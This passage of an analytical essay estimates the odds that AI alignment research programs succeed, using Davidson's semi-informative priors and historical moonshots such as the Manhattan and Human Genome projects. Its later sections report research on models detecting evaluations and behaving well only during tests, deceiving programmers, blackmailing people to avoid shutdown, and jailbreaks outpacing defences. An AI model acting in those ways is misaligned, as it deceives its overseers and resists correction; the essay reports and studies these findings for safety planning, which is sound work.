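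Davidson keeps the single imaginary, or "virtual", success but adds many more virtual failures. If the first-trial probability is 1/*X*, there is one success among *X* virtual observations. After *m* years of real failure, there is one success among *X* + *m* observations, so the chance of success in the next year is 1/(*X* + *m*).

The chance that the next year also fails is therefore (*X* + *m* − 1)/(*X* + *m*). For each later year, the top and bottom of the fraction both go up by one. The chance of *n* more failures in a row is the product of *n* such fractions:

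(*X* + *m* − 1)/(*X* + *m*) × (*X* + *m*)/(*X* + *m* + 1) × … × (*X* + *m* + *n* − 2)/(*X* + *m* + *n* − 1).

The bottom of each fraction cancels the top of the next, which leaves (*X* − 1 + *m*)/(*X* − 1 + *m* + *n*). Subtracting this from 1 gives the chance of at least one success in the next *n* years:

*n* / (*X* − 1 + *m* + *n*).

For AGI, Davidson sets *X* at 300. By the end of 2020, researchers had failed for 64 years, and 16 years remained until the end of 2036. The formula gives 16/(299 + 64 + 16), or 4.2%, which agrees with his published figure of 4%.

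The number of virtual successes determines how quickly failures lower the estimate. In an example from Epoch AI's *Grokking “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”* (2022), the first-trial probability is 1/100 and the first 100 trials fail. With one virtual success, the probability for the next trial falls to 1/200. With ten, it falls only to 1/110, because more virtual successes represent more confidence in the original estimate. The number makes little difference for a new program, which has no failures yet.

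For a new program, *m* is zero, and the formula gives these chances of success:

| First-trial probability | Within 10 years | Within 30 years | Within 100 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/1,000 | 1% | 3% | 9% |
| 1/300 | 3% | 9% | 25% |
| 1/100 | 9% | 23% | 50% |
| 1/50 | 17% | 38% | 67% |

Davidson counts only years in which researchers keep up a serious effort, so a funder should lower these figures for any program whose sponsor might drop it, as OpenAI did with Superalignment.

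### Why the wait gets longer

The formula also gives the median wait, the number of years within which success is 50% likely, as *n* = *X* − 1 + *m*. With a first-trial probability of 1/50, a new program has a median wait of 49 years. After ten years of failure, the median wait is 59 more years. Each failed year adds a year to the remaining wait because it is evidence that the problem is harder than people thought. Once a program is much older than *X* years, the remaining wait roughly equals its age, which is the pattern Turchi remembers from fusion.

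Failure changes the odds very little if people expected the problem to be hard. If the initial chance of success is 1/300 per year, ten failed years lower the chance of success in the following ten from 3.2% to 3.1%. If it is 1/50, they lower it from 17% to 14%. People who always thought alignment would be very difficult therefore have little reason to become more pessimistic just because researchers haven't solved it yet, though people who expected a quick solution have more.

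The growing wait makes sense only when a program's age is the best information available. Davidson's *Report on Semi-Informative Priors* gives the example of a building that has stood for a month. It would be silly to expect it to last only another month, because people know how long buildings usually stand. The Human Genome Project shows how badly the formula can do when there is a good measure of progress. By early 1999, the project had run for eight years without finishing. A first-trial probability of 1/50 would have given a median wait of 57 more years. But the managers could count the bases left to sequence, and the project finished in four years.

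### Are all years equal?

Critics object that a year at the start of a research effort differs greatly from a year near the end. A commenter on *Grokking semi informative priors over AI timelines*, the LessWrong forum's copy of Epoch AI's explanation, called the model worthless for this reason. The commenter argued that the earliest attempts at any invention have essentially no chance of success, and that later ones have little more until people meet the prerequisites, after which success becomes almost inevitable.

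Another commenter replied with the example of Thomas Edison's search for a light bulb filament. Edison tried thousands of plant materials, and each test was about as likely to work as the last. The critic answered that this search was only the last stage of a longer effort. Ancient Greek inventors couldn't have made an electric bulb in hundreds of years of trying, and someone had patented an incandescent bulb about 40 years before Edison's. It is reasonable to assume that each trial has the same chance of success when searching through many candidates once the prerequisites exist, but not during the work that comes before.

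Suppose a program needs three discoveries in a fixed order, and each year brings a 10% chance of making the next one. The program has a 7% chance of finishing within ten years. If it fails, its chance of finishing in the following ten years rises to 27%, because it has probably made at least one of the discoveries already. Under Davidson's formula, a failed decade can only lower the chance of success in the next one.

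Davidson tested his method against step-by-step models like this one, with both set to give the same chance of success over the first century. The step-by-step models gave much lower yearly chances at first, but after a few decades the two methods were within a factor of two of each other. That is good support for a forecast made 64 years after AI research began, but it helps much less with a new program, which is still in the period when the models disagree most. The ten-year figures are probably too high for a moonshot whose basic theory is still missing, and probably too low for one whose components already exist, as they did when DARPA started its vehicle security program.

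Researchers also do more work in some years than in others. In some versions of his method, Davidson defines a trial not as a year but as a fixed percentage increase in research effort or computing power. Both were growing so quickly in AI that his 4% estimate rises to 8% when he uses research effort and 15% when he uses computing power.

### What happened to the conjectures

Mathematical conjectures are a good test of the constant rate, because it is usually clear when someone has settled one. The figure of 1/170 a year comes from the research group AI Impacts, which studied how long notable conjectures had stayed open without picking them for difficulty. At that rate, a conjecture has about a 38% chance of staying open for 166 years, so it is not surprising that the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers, was still open at the end of 2025. Starting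 from 1/170 and counting those 166 years as failures, Davidson's formula gives a 1 in 336 chance of a proof in 2026.

The proof came that November. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (2026) reports that Levent Alpöge found it with Anthropic's AI model Claude. AI had already helped disprove two other well-known conjectures that year. In May, an OpenAI model disproved Paul Erdős's 1946 conjecture about how many pairs of points in a plane can lie exactly one unit apart, according to The Decoder. By July, an AI system had helped find a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture in algebra, which Terence Tao explains in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026).

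If each had a 1/170 chance of being resolved in a given year, the chance of all three being resolved in the same year would be about 1 in 5 million. But that calculation repeats the mistake of choosing cases after the outcomes are known. If 1,000 notable conjectures were open, about six would be resolved in an ordinary year, and people would hear most about the famous ones. The seven Millennium Prize problems are a fairer sample, since the Clay Mathematics Institute chose them in 2000. At a rate of 1/170 a year, we would expect about one of the seven to have been resolved by 2026. Yam News reported in late November that at least four were still open in whole or in part, so at most three had been fully resolved. Seven problems are too few to measure a change in the rate.

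The cause of the 2026 results provides better evidence. AI systems made all three possible within about seven months, and mathematicians had no comparable tools a few years earlier. The chance of settling a conjecture in a given year depends on the tools available, so a past rate can quickly become outdated.

If AI triples the useful research done each year, a funder can count three trials per year instead of one. Ten years then contain 30 trials, and the chance of success at 1/300 per trial rises from 3% to 9%. This adjustment is only fair for work that AI speeds up, which now includes writing proofs. But mathematicians had an exact statement of the Riemann hypothesis for the whole 167 years, and nobody has an exact statement of what it would mean for a general-purpose AI system to be safe.

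### On budget is not the same as possible

The largest dataset on ambitious projects belongs to Budzier's colleague Bent Flyvbjerg. strategy+business' *Why do large projects go over budget?* says it covers more than 16,000 projects in 136 countries since 1910, from Olympic Games to nuclear power plants. Flyvbjerg and Gardner's *How Big Things Get Done* reports success rates very close to Budzier's, including the 0.5% of projects that met their budget, schedule and promised benefits.

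Flyvbjerg's 0.5% is not a suitable base rate for a moonshot because it measures whether projects meet their targets for cost, schedule and use. Almost everyone who starts a railway or a stadium knows that such a thing can exist, whereas a moonshot team doesn't know whether its goal is possible with any method it can think of. The James Webb Space Telescope counts as a failure in Flyvbjerg's figures because it went 450% over budget, even though it works very well and is a triumph in astronomy. A moonshot team could also meet its budget and ten-year schedule without proving anything.

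Flyvbjerg's data still help estimate the chance that a project will finish on time. Of the projects that finished on budget, only about 18% also finished on time. If a safety method has to be ready by a certain date, the funder can estimate its chance of success by multiplying the chance that it is possible at all by the chance that it would then arrive in time.

Better planning would help alignment moonshots, though perhaps less than it helps construction projects. The Project Management Institute reports that projects that meet all three targets spend 20% to 30% of their cost on planning, while most projects spend 3% to 5%. Engineers can plan a metro line in that much detail because they know what they are building.

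### Counting the cases

The nine cases include ten programs with a moonshot-sized goal and a result clear enough to score: the Manhattan Project, the Human Genome Project, the government fusion programs, the War on Cancer, Grand Challenges in Global Health, the Fifth Generation project, Strategic Computing, the Human Brain Project, Superalignment and MIRI's mathematical research. This leaves out DARPA's portfolio, whose totals are unreliable, and the alignment programs whose outcomes are still undecided.

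| What counts as success | Which programs succeeded | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Producing something useful | Nearly all | Near 100% |
| Reaching the main goal or a major technical target | Manhattan, Genome, Fifth Generation | 30% |
| Reaching the main goal, even if late | Manhattan, Genome | 20% |
| Reaching it on time and close to budget | Genome | 10% |
| Quickly bringing the result people wanted | Manhattan, arguably | 0% or 10% |

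The choice of programs matters as much as the definition of success. Three programs with narrower goals mostly succeeded: the BRAIN Initiative's tools, DARPA's vehicle security program and the map of the fly brain. Adding them to the original ten raises the rate of reaching the main goal from 20% to 38%. Adding the four other wartime atomic programs instead lowers it to 14%. Even if the original ten were a random sample, 2 successes would be consistent with a long-run rate from about 3% to 56%.

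The programs aren't a random sample, so the count needs a correction for forgotten failures. If there were really three failures for every one in the count, the 8 failures would become 24, and the success rate would fall to 2 in 26, or about 8%. If there were ten, the rate would be 2 in 82, or about 2%.

These corrected rates can be compared with Davidson's by converting them to first-trial probabilities. Both successes came within 15 years, and an 8% chance of success in that time implies a first-trial probability of about 1/180, while a 2% chance implies about 1/600. Both are inside his preferred range of 1/1,000 to 1/100. Over ten years, they give chances of about 5% and just under 2%. The agreement is mildly reassuring, but both corrected rates rely on a guess about how many failures are missing.

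The two best lists drawn up in advance also suggest a low chance of success. Each of the Gates Foundation's grants probably had less than a 10% chance of saving many lives within ten years, and roughly 2% to 3% of DARPA's programs had a disruptive result. The combined evidence supports a starting estimate of a 1% to 10% chance that an alignment moonshot will reach its stated goal within ten years. If a funder needs a single number, 3% or 4% is reasonable.

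That estimate changes a lot if the funder asks a different question. Only one of the two successful programs arguably brought the result people wanted, so the chance that a moonshot makes AI much safer within ten years might be nearer 2%. For a verified sandbox or a map of a mouse brain, the programs with narrower goals are a better comparison, and 40% could be too low. The advisers' estimates of 1% and 10% are at the edges of the reasonable range, and the adviser who told the funder 40% is probably thinking of a more modest project.

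## Features that went with success and failure

A starting estimate of 1% to 10% ignores everything specific to a proposal. To adjust it, a funder needs to know which features the successful programs shared and the others lacked. Four features of the problem seem likely to matter: theory that already shows the goal is possible, an end point anyone can check, a tool that is already improving, and fast tests. Four features of the organization might also matter: several routes at once, authority to change course, steady funding, and a user waiting for the result.

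The table scores each case on these features as they stood when serious spending began. Brain mapping and the Human Brain Project have separate rows because their results were so different. The scores are judgments, and a reasonable person could disagree with several of them.

| Case | Theory | Clear end point | Improving tool | Fast tests | Several routes | Can change course | Steady money | Waiting user | Goal reached |
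|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manhattan Project | Yes | Yes | No | Partly | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Human Genome Project | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Partly | Yes | Partly | Yes | Yes |
| Software verification | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Unclear | Unclear | Partly | Yes |
| Brain mapping (worm, fly) | Yes | Yes | Yes | Partly | Yes | Unclear | Partly | Yes | Yes |
| Fusion | Yes | Yes | Partly | No | Yes | Partly | No | Partly | Not yet |
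| War on Cancer | No | No | No | No | Yes | Partly | Yes | Yes | No |
| 1980s AI programs | No | Partly | Yes | Partly | Partly | Yes | Partly | Partly | No |
| Human Brain Project | No | No | Yes | No | No | Yes | Partly | Partly | No |
| Alignment's programs | No | Partly | Yes | Partly | Yes | Yes | Partly | Partly | Not so far |
| DARPA's portfolio | Varies | Usually | Varies | Varies | Yes | Yes | Partly | Varies | Sometimes |

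Excluding DARPA's mixed portfolio, the table lists four programs that are successes and five that are not. Theory and a clear end point best separate the two groups. All four successes had both, and only fusion did among the other five. Fast tests are the next best separator, since none of the five fully had them. The remaining features appear in both groups.

This pattern could easily be a coincidence. Five "yes" marks placed at random among the nine rows would cover all four successes about 4% of the time. With eight unrelated features, at least one would match that well about 28% of the time. The scoring also wasn't blind to outcomes. In 1971 many capable scientists believed that viruses caused most human cancers. If they had been right, people would now say that the War on Cancer started from sound theory.

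### Features of the problem

Fusion shows that sound theory isn't enough. Physicists understood the reaction, but not the turbulence that let heat escape. A funder should therefore ask whether the theory covers the hardest step.

A program can also succeed without a theory that covers every step. The government's official account, as cited in Lenfle's *The strategy of parallel approaches in projects with unforeseeable uncertainty* (2011), described the nuclear physics of 1940 as largely "an art, rather than a science". The implosion bomb then required the physicists to study how materials flow under extreme pressure, a subject unfamiliar to them. Gillier and Lenfle, in *Experimenting in the Unknown*, found that the implosion experiments went ahead without adequate theory or instruments.

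A working technique can sometimes take the place of theory. Arizona State University's *Experts detail 'rules' of technological fixes* summarizes an argument by the policy scholars Daniel Sarewitz and Richard Nelson, who compare vaccination with teaching children to read. Both have attracted much research, but only vaccination has made dramatic progress. Vaccines contain most of what is needed to prevent the disease, people can easily see whether they work, and for more than 200 years researchers have had a basic technique to improve, which came from trial and error guided by folk wisdom. Teaching depends much more on the people doing it, and no method has become dominant. Sarewitz and Nelson advise funders not to expect quick solutions to problems like teaching reading, though research on them may still produce useful knowledge.

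A **clear end point** goes with success partly by definition, because nobody can confirm that a program has reached a vague goal. It doesn't guarantee success, as fusion shows. An **improving tool** helps only if it makes the hardest part easier. The Human Brain Project had ever faster supercomputers but no wiring diagram of the brain to run on them, and better ordinary computers made Japan's specialized machines obsolete. The Manhattan Project succeeded even though it had to invent its main tools.

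The Manhattan Project is also an exception to the rule about **fast tests**. Its scientists could run many smaller experiments, but they tested a complete implosion bomb only once before one was used. Fusion researchers had more difficulty because they couldn't learn enough from small machines about how a large one would behave.

A larger study gives some support to the idea that success depends partly on the problem itself. In *The State of the Entrepreneurial State*, Batbaatar, Larsson and colleagues (2024) collected 28 papers describing 49 "missions", ambitious innovation projects mostly led by governments. They coded 33% as successes, 8% as failures and 59% as still under way. Technological and agricultural missions tended to do better than those with broad social or ecological aims. There were exceptions, such as the Metroliner, an American high-speed rail project that failed even though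 it had a fairly well-defined technical goal and began around the same time as Apollo.

The percentages imply that about 16 of the 20 finished missions succeeded, or 80%. This is not a usable base rate. Batbaatar and colleagues warn that researchers tend to write about missions that survived, and they judged success from the papers' own descriptions. Only about half of the missions had a deadline, so some could stay "ongoing" indefinitely. None of the evaluations compared costs with benefits. The difference between technological and social missions is more believable than the success rate, but clear goals also make success easier to demonstrate.

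### Features of the organization

The usual argument for trying **several routes** is that one may work if the others fail. If each route independently has a 30% chance of working, two routes give a 51% chance that at least one will work, three give 66%, four give 76% and five give 83%. The second route adds 21 percentage points, while the fifth adds only 7. Lenfle reports that economists at the RAND Corporation, a research organization that advised the US Air Force, also found that the benefit of adding routes fell quickly after three or four.

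The Manhattan Project also gained from its extra routes because enrichment methods that had been competitors worked better in sequence. In the spring of 1944, the project had plutonium but no bomb design that would work with it, and too little uranium-235 for its uranium bomb design. That June the physicist Robert Oppenheimer, who ran Los Alamos, suggested reviving thermal diffusion, a separation method that the project's leaders had rejected as less promising. Thermal diffusion could enrich uranium only slightly, but the other plants could use the result as their starting material. Groves gave a contractor 90 days to build 21 copies of the navy's experimental plant. By the following spring, the best arrangement was to pass uranium through the thermal plant, then the porous barriers, then the magnets.

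Pursuing several routes helps much less if they all depend on the same uncertain assumption. If that assumption has a 50% chance of being false, and every route would fail without it, the four routes' combined chance of success falls from 76% to 38%. Fusion researchers tried many designs, but most of the magnetic ones had to contend with turbulent plasma.

**Steady money** and a **waiting user** are also unreliable signs of success. The War on Cancer had both, and brain mapping has advanced despite large changes in the BRAIN Initiative's budget. Demand does help a finished technology get adopted, as GAO found at DARPA. But the stealth aircraft succeeded despite doubts from the Air Force, its intended user. Cheney and Van Atta write that the Air Force saw limited value in a stealthy strike aircraft because it expected the design to fly much worse.

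### When does the DARPA model work?

**Authority to change course** is central to the DARPA model, and researchers have studied it more closely than the other organizational features. For *Rethinking the Role of the State in Technology Development*, Fuchs interviewed about 50 people involved with four computer-chip technologies that one DARPA office supported between 1992 and 2008. She found that, besides choosing among proposals, program managers brought researchers together, funded people with similar ideas, made them present their work to each other, and helped convince companies that an idea was worth pursuing.

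A professor showed a program manager two measurements suggesting that adding germanium to silicon would usefully change its electrical properties. The manager replied that "two dots don't make a program" and asked for a third. The professor faxed it the next day and received a small grant. The manager also called an IBM scientist who had been working on the same idea and gave him about $2 million. In another case, the manager paid IBM and a government-funded laboratory to develop competing versions of a technology, and both succeeded.

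Fuchs found that these habits survived a change of director in 2001. After the change, universities' share of DARPA's funding fell by nearly half, and projects had to pass strict reviews, typically every six to nine months. Her account suggests that the model works best when promising ideas already exist but the people who have them aren't working together. It can't show how often the model succeeds, because she studied only four technologies, all important to the chip industry, and had no comparison group of failed programs.

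The best quantitative evidence comes from ARPA-E, the energy agency modeled on DARPA. Its program directors see outside experts' scores for each proposal but can ignore them. In *Uncertainty and Individual Discretion in Allocating Research Funds*, Goldstein and Kearney (2024) analyzed 1,216 proposals from 2009 to 2015 and 165 completed projects. They found that if each program had funded the proposals with the highest average scores, about 55% of the completed projects would not have been funded. Program directors tended to choose proposals that at least one reviewer rated highly, even if another rated them poorly.

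These lower-scoring projects did about as well as the others in producing publications, patent applications and commercial activity. But the estimates are imprecise. For publications, the true difference could plausibly be anywhere from about 20 percentage points worse to 9 points better. Projects that had received at least one especially low score were 14 points less likely to produce a patent application. Goldstein and Kearney couldn't observe what would have happened to the rejected proposals, and the data end only six years after the first projects began. The study is decent evidence that program directors can take more risks without obviously reducing short-term output, but it doesn't show that doing so leads to more breakthroughs.

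Goldstein and Kearney (2020) also studied what happened after projects started. In *Know when to fold 'em*, they found that ARPA-E's staff often modified projects, especially their timelines, and reacted more to poor performance than to strong performance. This is probably less useful to a funder with a single moonshot, who may have nowhere else to put the money.

In *How I Learned to Stop Worrying and Love Intelligible Failure*, published in Issues in Science and Technology, the temporary first leader of a health agency modeled on DARPA recalls worrying that the agency might copy DARPA's appearance without its substance, and argues that it's time to test predictions about what makes the DARPA model work.

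### Scoring the two moonshots

The next table scores the main sub-goals of provable safety and whole-brain emulation on the four problem features.

| Moonshot | Sub-goal | Theory | Clear end point | Improving tool | Fast tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Provable safety | Verify ordinary software | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Provable safety | Keep a machine within simple limits | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
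| Provable safety | Prove properties of large neural networks | Partly | Yes | Partly | Yes |
| Provable safety | Define harm in general | No | No | Partly | No |
| Provable safety | Model how people respond to AI | No | Partly | Partly | No |
| Emulation | Map a mouse brain | Yes | Yes | Yes | Partly |
| Emulation | Record a whole brain's activity | Partly | Yes | Yes | Partly |
| Emulation | Find the rules for learning | No | Partly | Partly | No |
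| Emulation | Run a faithful human emulation | Partly | No | Yes | No |

Verifying software and mapping a mouse brain look like the Human Genome Project, while defining harm and finding the rules for learning look more like the War on Cancer in 1971. A program that must achieve all its sub-goals can't make up for a low chance on one by doing well on the rest. If four sub-goals have independent chances of 90%, 90%, 60% and 5%, the average is 61%, but the chance of achieving all four is 2.4%.

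The organizational features are more encouraging, partly because a funder can supply some of them. Researchers are already trying several routes to each moonshot. ARIA has shown that it will change course, and its cybersecurity projects have likely users, although demand for a full safety guarantee is much less certain. Neuroscientists are eager to use brain maps, but funding for mapping has been unsteady, and far fewer people want a human emulation. A funder could remove some common causes of failure by promising either field ten years of money and a manager with wide authority, but that wouldn't supply the missing theory.

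### Updating the odds

Suppose a funder starts with a 10% chance of success, which means odds of 1 to 9. The proposal has one favorable feature, such as an end point anyone can check, that triples the odds to 3 to 9. It also has one unfavorable feature, such as missing theory, that quarters them to 0.75 to 9. The new probability is

0.75 / (0.75 + 9) = 7.7%, or about 8%.

With a prior of 4%, the same two adjustments give about 3%. In both cases the adjustments nearly cancel out, so the prior matters more.

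The ratios of three and one-quarter are invented, not calculated from the table of past cases. None of the four successes in the table lacked theory, so calculated ratios would give a program without theory no chance of success, which is absurd. Nine cases chosen with hindsight can't establish which features cause success. Sponsors may also give steady money and wide authority to programs that already look promising, which would make those features seem more helpful than they are.

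Features also overlap. Good theory often makes it easier to define a clear end point, so a proposal with one will often have the other. A funder who triples the odds for each feature raises a 10% chance to 50%, but if the second feature adds no new information, the chance should be 25%. Similarly, a funder who has already chosen a low prior because the comparison programs lacked theory shouldn't lower it again because the proposal lacks theory too.

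## Where alignment differs from these programs

People who doubt that past programs are a guide to alignment point out that AI systems change every few months, whereas the human genome stayed the same during the 13 years laboratories spent sequencing it. They also cite competition, unreliable tests and the risk of irreversible failure. Optimists reply that alignment researchers have advantages that fusion and cancer researchers never had.

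### A moving target

Sammy Martin's *Ten Levels of AI Alignment Difficulty* (2023) ranks alignment problems by the technique needed to solve them. At level 2, developers only need to train a system on people's ratings of its behavior. At level 6, they also need tools that detect deception inside the network. At level 8, experiments are useless or too dangerous, so researchers need a theory in advance. Martin guessed that GPT-4 was between levels 2 and 3, roughly matching the techniques developers were using, but that its successor might need level 5 techniques. Researchers would then have to keep their methods ahead of each new system.

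Evan Hubinger, who leads a team at Anthropic that stress-tests alignment methods, explains in *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (2025) how new problems could appear as models get stronger. A model trained on human text can imitate many characters, including its own guess at how a superintelligent AI would behave. Training selects against that character while the model is too weak to play it well, but may start to favor it once the model is stronger. If the character is misaligned, it could be much better at hiding it than the characters researchers have seen so far.

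The computer scientist Boaz Barak sketched the trend in *The state of AI safety in four fake graphs* (2026). He thinks models have become more aligned as they have become more capable, but not quickly enough to match the rising stakes. The graphs are "fake" because they show his intuitions rather than data. Success is less likely when the problem keeps changing, especially for methods tied to one kind of system, as in the AI programs of the 1980s.

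### A deadline set by rivals

Alignment researchers need to succeed before an AI company builds the systems they are trying to make safe. The Human Genome Project also had a competitor, but if Celera had finished first, the world would still have had a genome sequence, though perhaps an expensive one. In MIRI's *AGI Ruin* (2022), Eliezer Yudkowsky predicts that two years after one developer can destroy the world with AI, five others will be able to, so one careful company can't remove this deadline by waiting. He thinks even an agreement among all the powerful developers would only postpone it, unless progress in hardware and software stopped worldwide.

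The deadline could also come sooner than people expect. The philosopher William MacAskill, commenting on *A reply to MacAskill on If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, guesses that once AI fully automates AI research, the field will make three to five years of progress in one. If dangerous systems are ten years away at the current pace and AI takes over the research after five, the remaining five years of progress would take 12 to 20 months. A safety program would then have less than seven years instead of ten. With a first-trial probability of 1/300, the program's chance of success would fall from about 3% to about 2%.

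That calculation assumes safety research doesn't speed up too. Paul Christiano, the founder of ARC, argues in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022) that AI systems able to double the pace of AI research could also greatly accelerate work on alignment. If both sped up equally, the program would again have ten years' worth of research and a 3% chance of success.

Whether they would speed up equally depends on the work. Joe Carlsmith (2025) separates empirical alignment research, which people can check by experiment, from conceptual research, which they check mostly by thinking. He is optimistic about automating the first but warns that experts disagree about which existing alignment research is good, so they may struggle to judge an AI's contributions. The deadline is therefore most damaging to programs that need new concepts, such as a general definition of harm, or slow laboratory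 work, such as emulation.

### No decisive test

Alignment has no equivalent of the New Mexico bomb test. Christiano concedes that companies can probably build valuable AI products without solving alignment, so events may not force people to solve it in time.

Alignment researchers can still measure some of what they care about. Jan Leike, who led OpenAI's Superalignment team and now leads alignment research at Anthropic, describes the best current method in *Alignment is not solved* (2026). An AI auditor puts the model in a tempting situation, such as an imminent shutdown that it could prevent by harming people, and tries to make it misbehave. A second AI judges the result. Leike calls this method very imperfect, but people can read the transcripts and check the judge's verdict. Once models do things that people can't follow, he expects the work to resemble improving a score on a test that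 researchers can't see and don't fully trust.

A capable system might also recognize a test and behave well until it is over. Suppose there is a 20% chance that a model is misaligned, and a test catches 90% of misaligned models and never fails an aligned one. A pass lowers the chance of misalignment to about 2%. If misaligned models recognize the test half the time and then behave perfectly, a pass lowers it only to about 12%.

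Hubinger sees signs that models are getting better at telling when they are being evaluated. Leike thinks this explains little of the recent improvement. His team found and removed a set of training data that was making Claude Opus 4.5 much more aware of tests. The final model was less aware of tests and less misaligned. This is good evidence about that model, but it can't rule out test awareness that the team's methods failed to detect.

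Hubinger hopes to look inside the model, because a more capable model can act better during a test but won't necessarily be better at not thinking about the test. This would help a great deal if researchers could reliably read a large network, but they can't yet. Without a trustworthy test, a confirmed success is less likely, even if some method does work.

### The first critical try

Yudkowsky argues that science normally depends on unlimited retries, but at some point people will run an AI system powerful enough to kill everyone if it is misaligned, and if they get that wrong, they can't try again. He attributes most of the danger to this lack of retries. He thinks alignment is possible, and says people could probably build an aligned superintelligence in six months if they had a textbook from a hundred years in the future. He isn't asking for a mathematical proof, and would count any outcome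 with survivors as a success.

Retries raise a program's odds of success in the same way that extra routes do. Several successful programs, including DARPA's desert races and the National Ignition Facility, needed more than one attempt.

*If AI alignment is only as hard as building the steam engine* applies this to a much easier problem. In its example, an engineer in 1765 has to build the first steam-powered vehicle and will die if it has a serious fault. The engineer can draw on plenty of earlier experience with steam pumps. Nicolas-Joseph Cugnot built such a vehicle in 1769 and allegedly crashed it into a wall because it had no brakes, which steam pumps had never needed.

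Christiano agrees that there will be a first critical try but argues that people can learn from failures before it. The engineer could build a small model, watch it roll down a slope and realize it needs brakes. Christiano also expects developers to keep training their systems as they gradually become more intelligent, so the developers' methods won't have to work across one huge jump in intelligence.

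Yudkowsky counters that some problems won't show up in weaker systems. His example is deliberate deception of the programmers, and he guesses that about half of the alignment problems of superintelligence will first appear after deception does. Christiano replies that researchers can study deception in advance. If they fail to solve it, the later problems hardly matter, and if they succeed, they can observe those problems without being deceived. This is a strong reply as long as researchers can tell that they have solved deception.

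Adrià Garriga-Alonso, a researcher who left his AI safety job in December 2025, goes further and rejects the idea of a critical try. Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved* quotes his argument that developers can fail many times and still recover, because no new model will gain a decisive advantage over everyone else. He reasons that new models need enormous capital and improve fairly slowly during training, and that progress has been very smooth. But smooth progress doesn't guarantee that people will notice they are losing the ability to correct their mistakes. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, thinks problems are especially likely as AI becomes more powerful than humans, because it will have many more possible actions, including ways to hide what it is doing.

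The possibility of irreversible failure lowers the odds of success for any approach that relies on trial and error. It also strengthens the case for provable safety, although a safety proof relies on a model of the world, and people might discover that the model is wrong only when a failure can't be reversed.

### Cheap experiments on exact copies

Alignment researchers can copy a model exactly, rerun its training with one part changed, and record every number inside it. Cancer researchers cannot rerun a patient's life, and a fusion team may wait a decade for its next machine.

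Leike gives the best evidence that this speed matters. Early in 2025 he was nervous enough about misaligned models to write an internal memo. Most of the leading models were willing to blackmail people to avoid being shut down. His colleagues wrote training examples and exercises aimed at this kind of behavior, and its rate in their tests fell to essentially zero starting with Claude Sonnet 4.5, released that September. The auditors also found much less misalignment overall in Claude Opus 4.5, released in November, than in the models from May. OpenAI's and Google's models improved over about the same period.

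In *Alignment will happen by default. What's next?* (2025), Garriga-Alonso describes another simple fix that worked. Cundy and Gleave trained a detector to spot lies from a model's internal activity, then used it to reward honesty. In their test, the model's rate of lying fell from 25% to 5%. They never updated the detector during training, so the model could have learned to fool it, but it apparently didn't.

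Researchers can also create misaligned models on purpose, called model organisms. Because they know what is wrong with each model, they can check whether a method finds and fixes it. Hubinger wants to use model organisms to study training on long tasks, such as running a business, which could reward a model for gaining money and influence. Developers have done little of this training so far, so model organisms offer some chance to learn about the danger before it appears in real products.

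Fast experiments considerably raise the odds of solving problems that people can already reproduce and measure, but they have helped much less with other problems. Leike's team spent a good part of 2025 working on how to oversee difficult tasks with no clear right answer, made little progress and doesn't really know why.

### Methods that improve with the systems

Alignment also differs from cancer research because better AI can help researchers supervise AI, while a stronger tumor doesn't help oncologists. Garriga-Alonso proposes using each aligned model to help align its successor, and Leike expects safeguards to improve incrementally alongside the models. By early 2026, Claude was writing almost all of the research code for Leike's team and reading most of the transcripts.

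Barak reports that researchers haven't seen much scheming or collusion among models, so they can use some models to monitor others. He calls this perhaps the most important good news in AI safety so far. He also thinks models have arguably advanced beyond what humans can reliably supervise, and that their alignment has kept improving anyway. A few months earlier, Hubinger had taken a different view of supervision, writing that people could still understand what models did by reviewing it directly. If Barak is right, alignment methods have already kept working through part of the transition that worries Hubinger most.

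Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) examines whether models can speed up alignment research as they have sped up AI development. In later work, Anthropic built agents that search the literature, propose a method and try to fix one alignment failure at a time. The company chose failures with objective benchmarks, partly because an automated researcher can be dangerous when fallible human judgment is the only check on its mistakes. This was a sensible precaution, but it means the agents work on the problems that were already easiest to measure.

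When models supervise their successors, every step also has to succeed. If each model has a 95% chance of passing on good alignment, and nobody catches the failures, the chance that ten generations all succeed is about 60%. A commenter on Leike's post argues that human science corrects itself because different groups make different mistakes. If copies of one model do most of the research, they may all make the same mistake. Barak doesn't believe that AI can simply take over the problem. He expects many rounds of experiments, and points out that companies will keep using AI for more dangerous work in the meantime.

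### Opponents that adapt

Cancer research, computer security and weapons design share more of alignment's difficulties than genome sequencing does. A cancer drug leaves resistant cells to multiply, hackers respond to a software patch by looking for another hole, and a stealthier aircraft gives the other side a reason to build better radar.

Programs in these fields rarely finish, but they can do a lot of good. The American cancer death rate has fallen by about a third from its peak without a general cure. DARPA's quadcopter withstood professional attackers after researchers rebuilt it. AI security is less encouraging so far. Garriga-Alonso cites a study of jailbreaks, which are prompts that get around a model's safeguards. In every model tested, extra computing power improved attacks faster than it improved defensive training, though the trend might eventually favor defenders of larger models.

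A funder who used this class would expect lasting improvement to be fairly common and a complete solution to be very rare. But alignment may be easier in one way, because developers shape an AI system from the start, whereas doctors don't design tumors. Christiano compares this to animal breeding, and thinks that people bred for friendliness and obedience would probably turn out friendly and obedient. Alignment may also be harder, because an AI system could plan, unlike a tumor. Most security failures are also survivable, and the DARPA vehicles became secure only after they had failed, but an alignment failure might not leave a chance to fix the system.

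Research against adaptive opponents is a better comparison than genome sequencing for any attempt to guarantee how a highly capable AI will behave. Genome sequencing is a good comparison for proving that ordinary software meets a fixed specification. It also suits much of the work on brain emulation, since a preserved brain doesn't change in response to the people mapping it. Emulation's main disadvantage is the time it would take. Carlsmith supports it as a possible source of better researchers, but fears it would require AI developers to hold back for too long.

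### From trivial to impossible

In 2023 Chris Olah, a researcher at Anthropic, published an informal scale of how difficult alignment might be. It runs from trivial to impossible, with the steam engine, the Apollo program and P versus NP as successive steps in between. P versus NP is the open question in computer science of whether a computer can quickly solve every problem whose answers it can quickly check.

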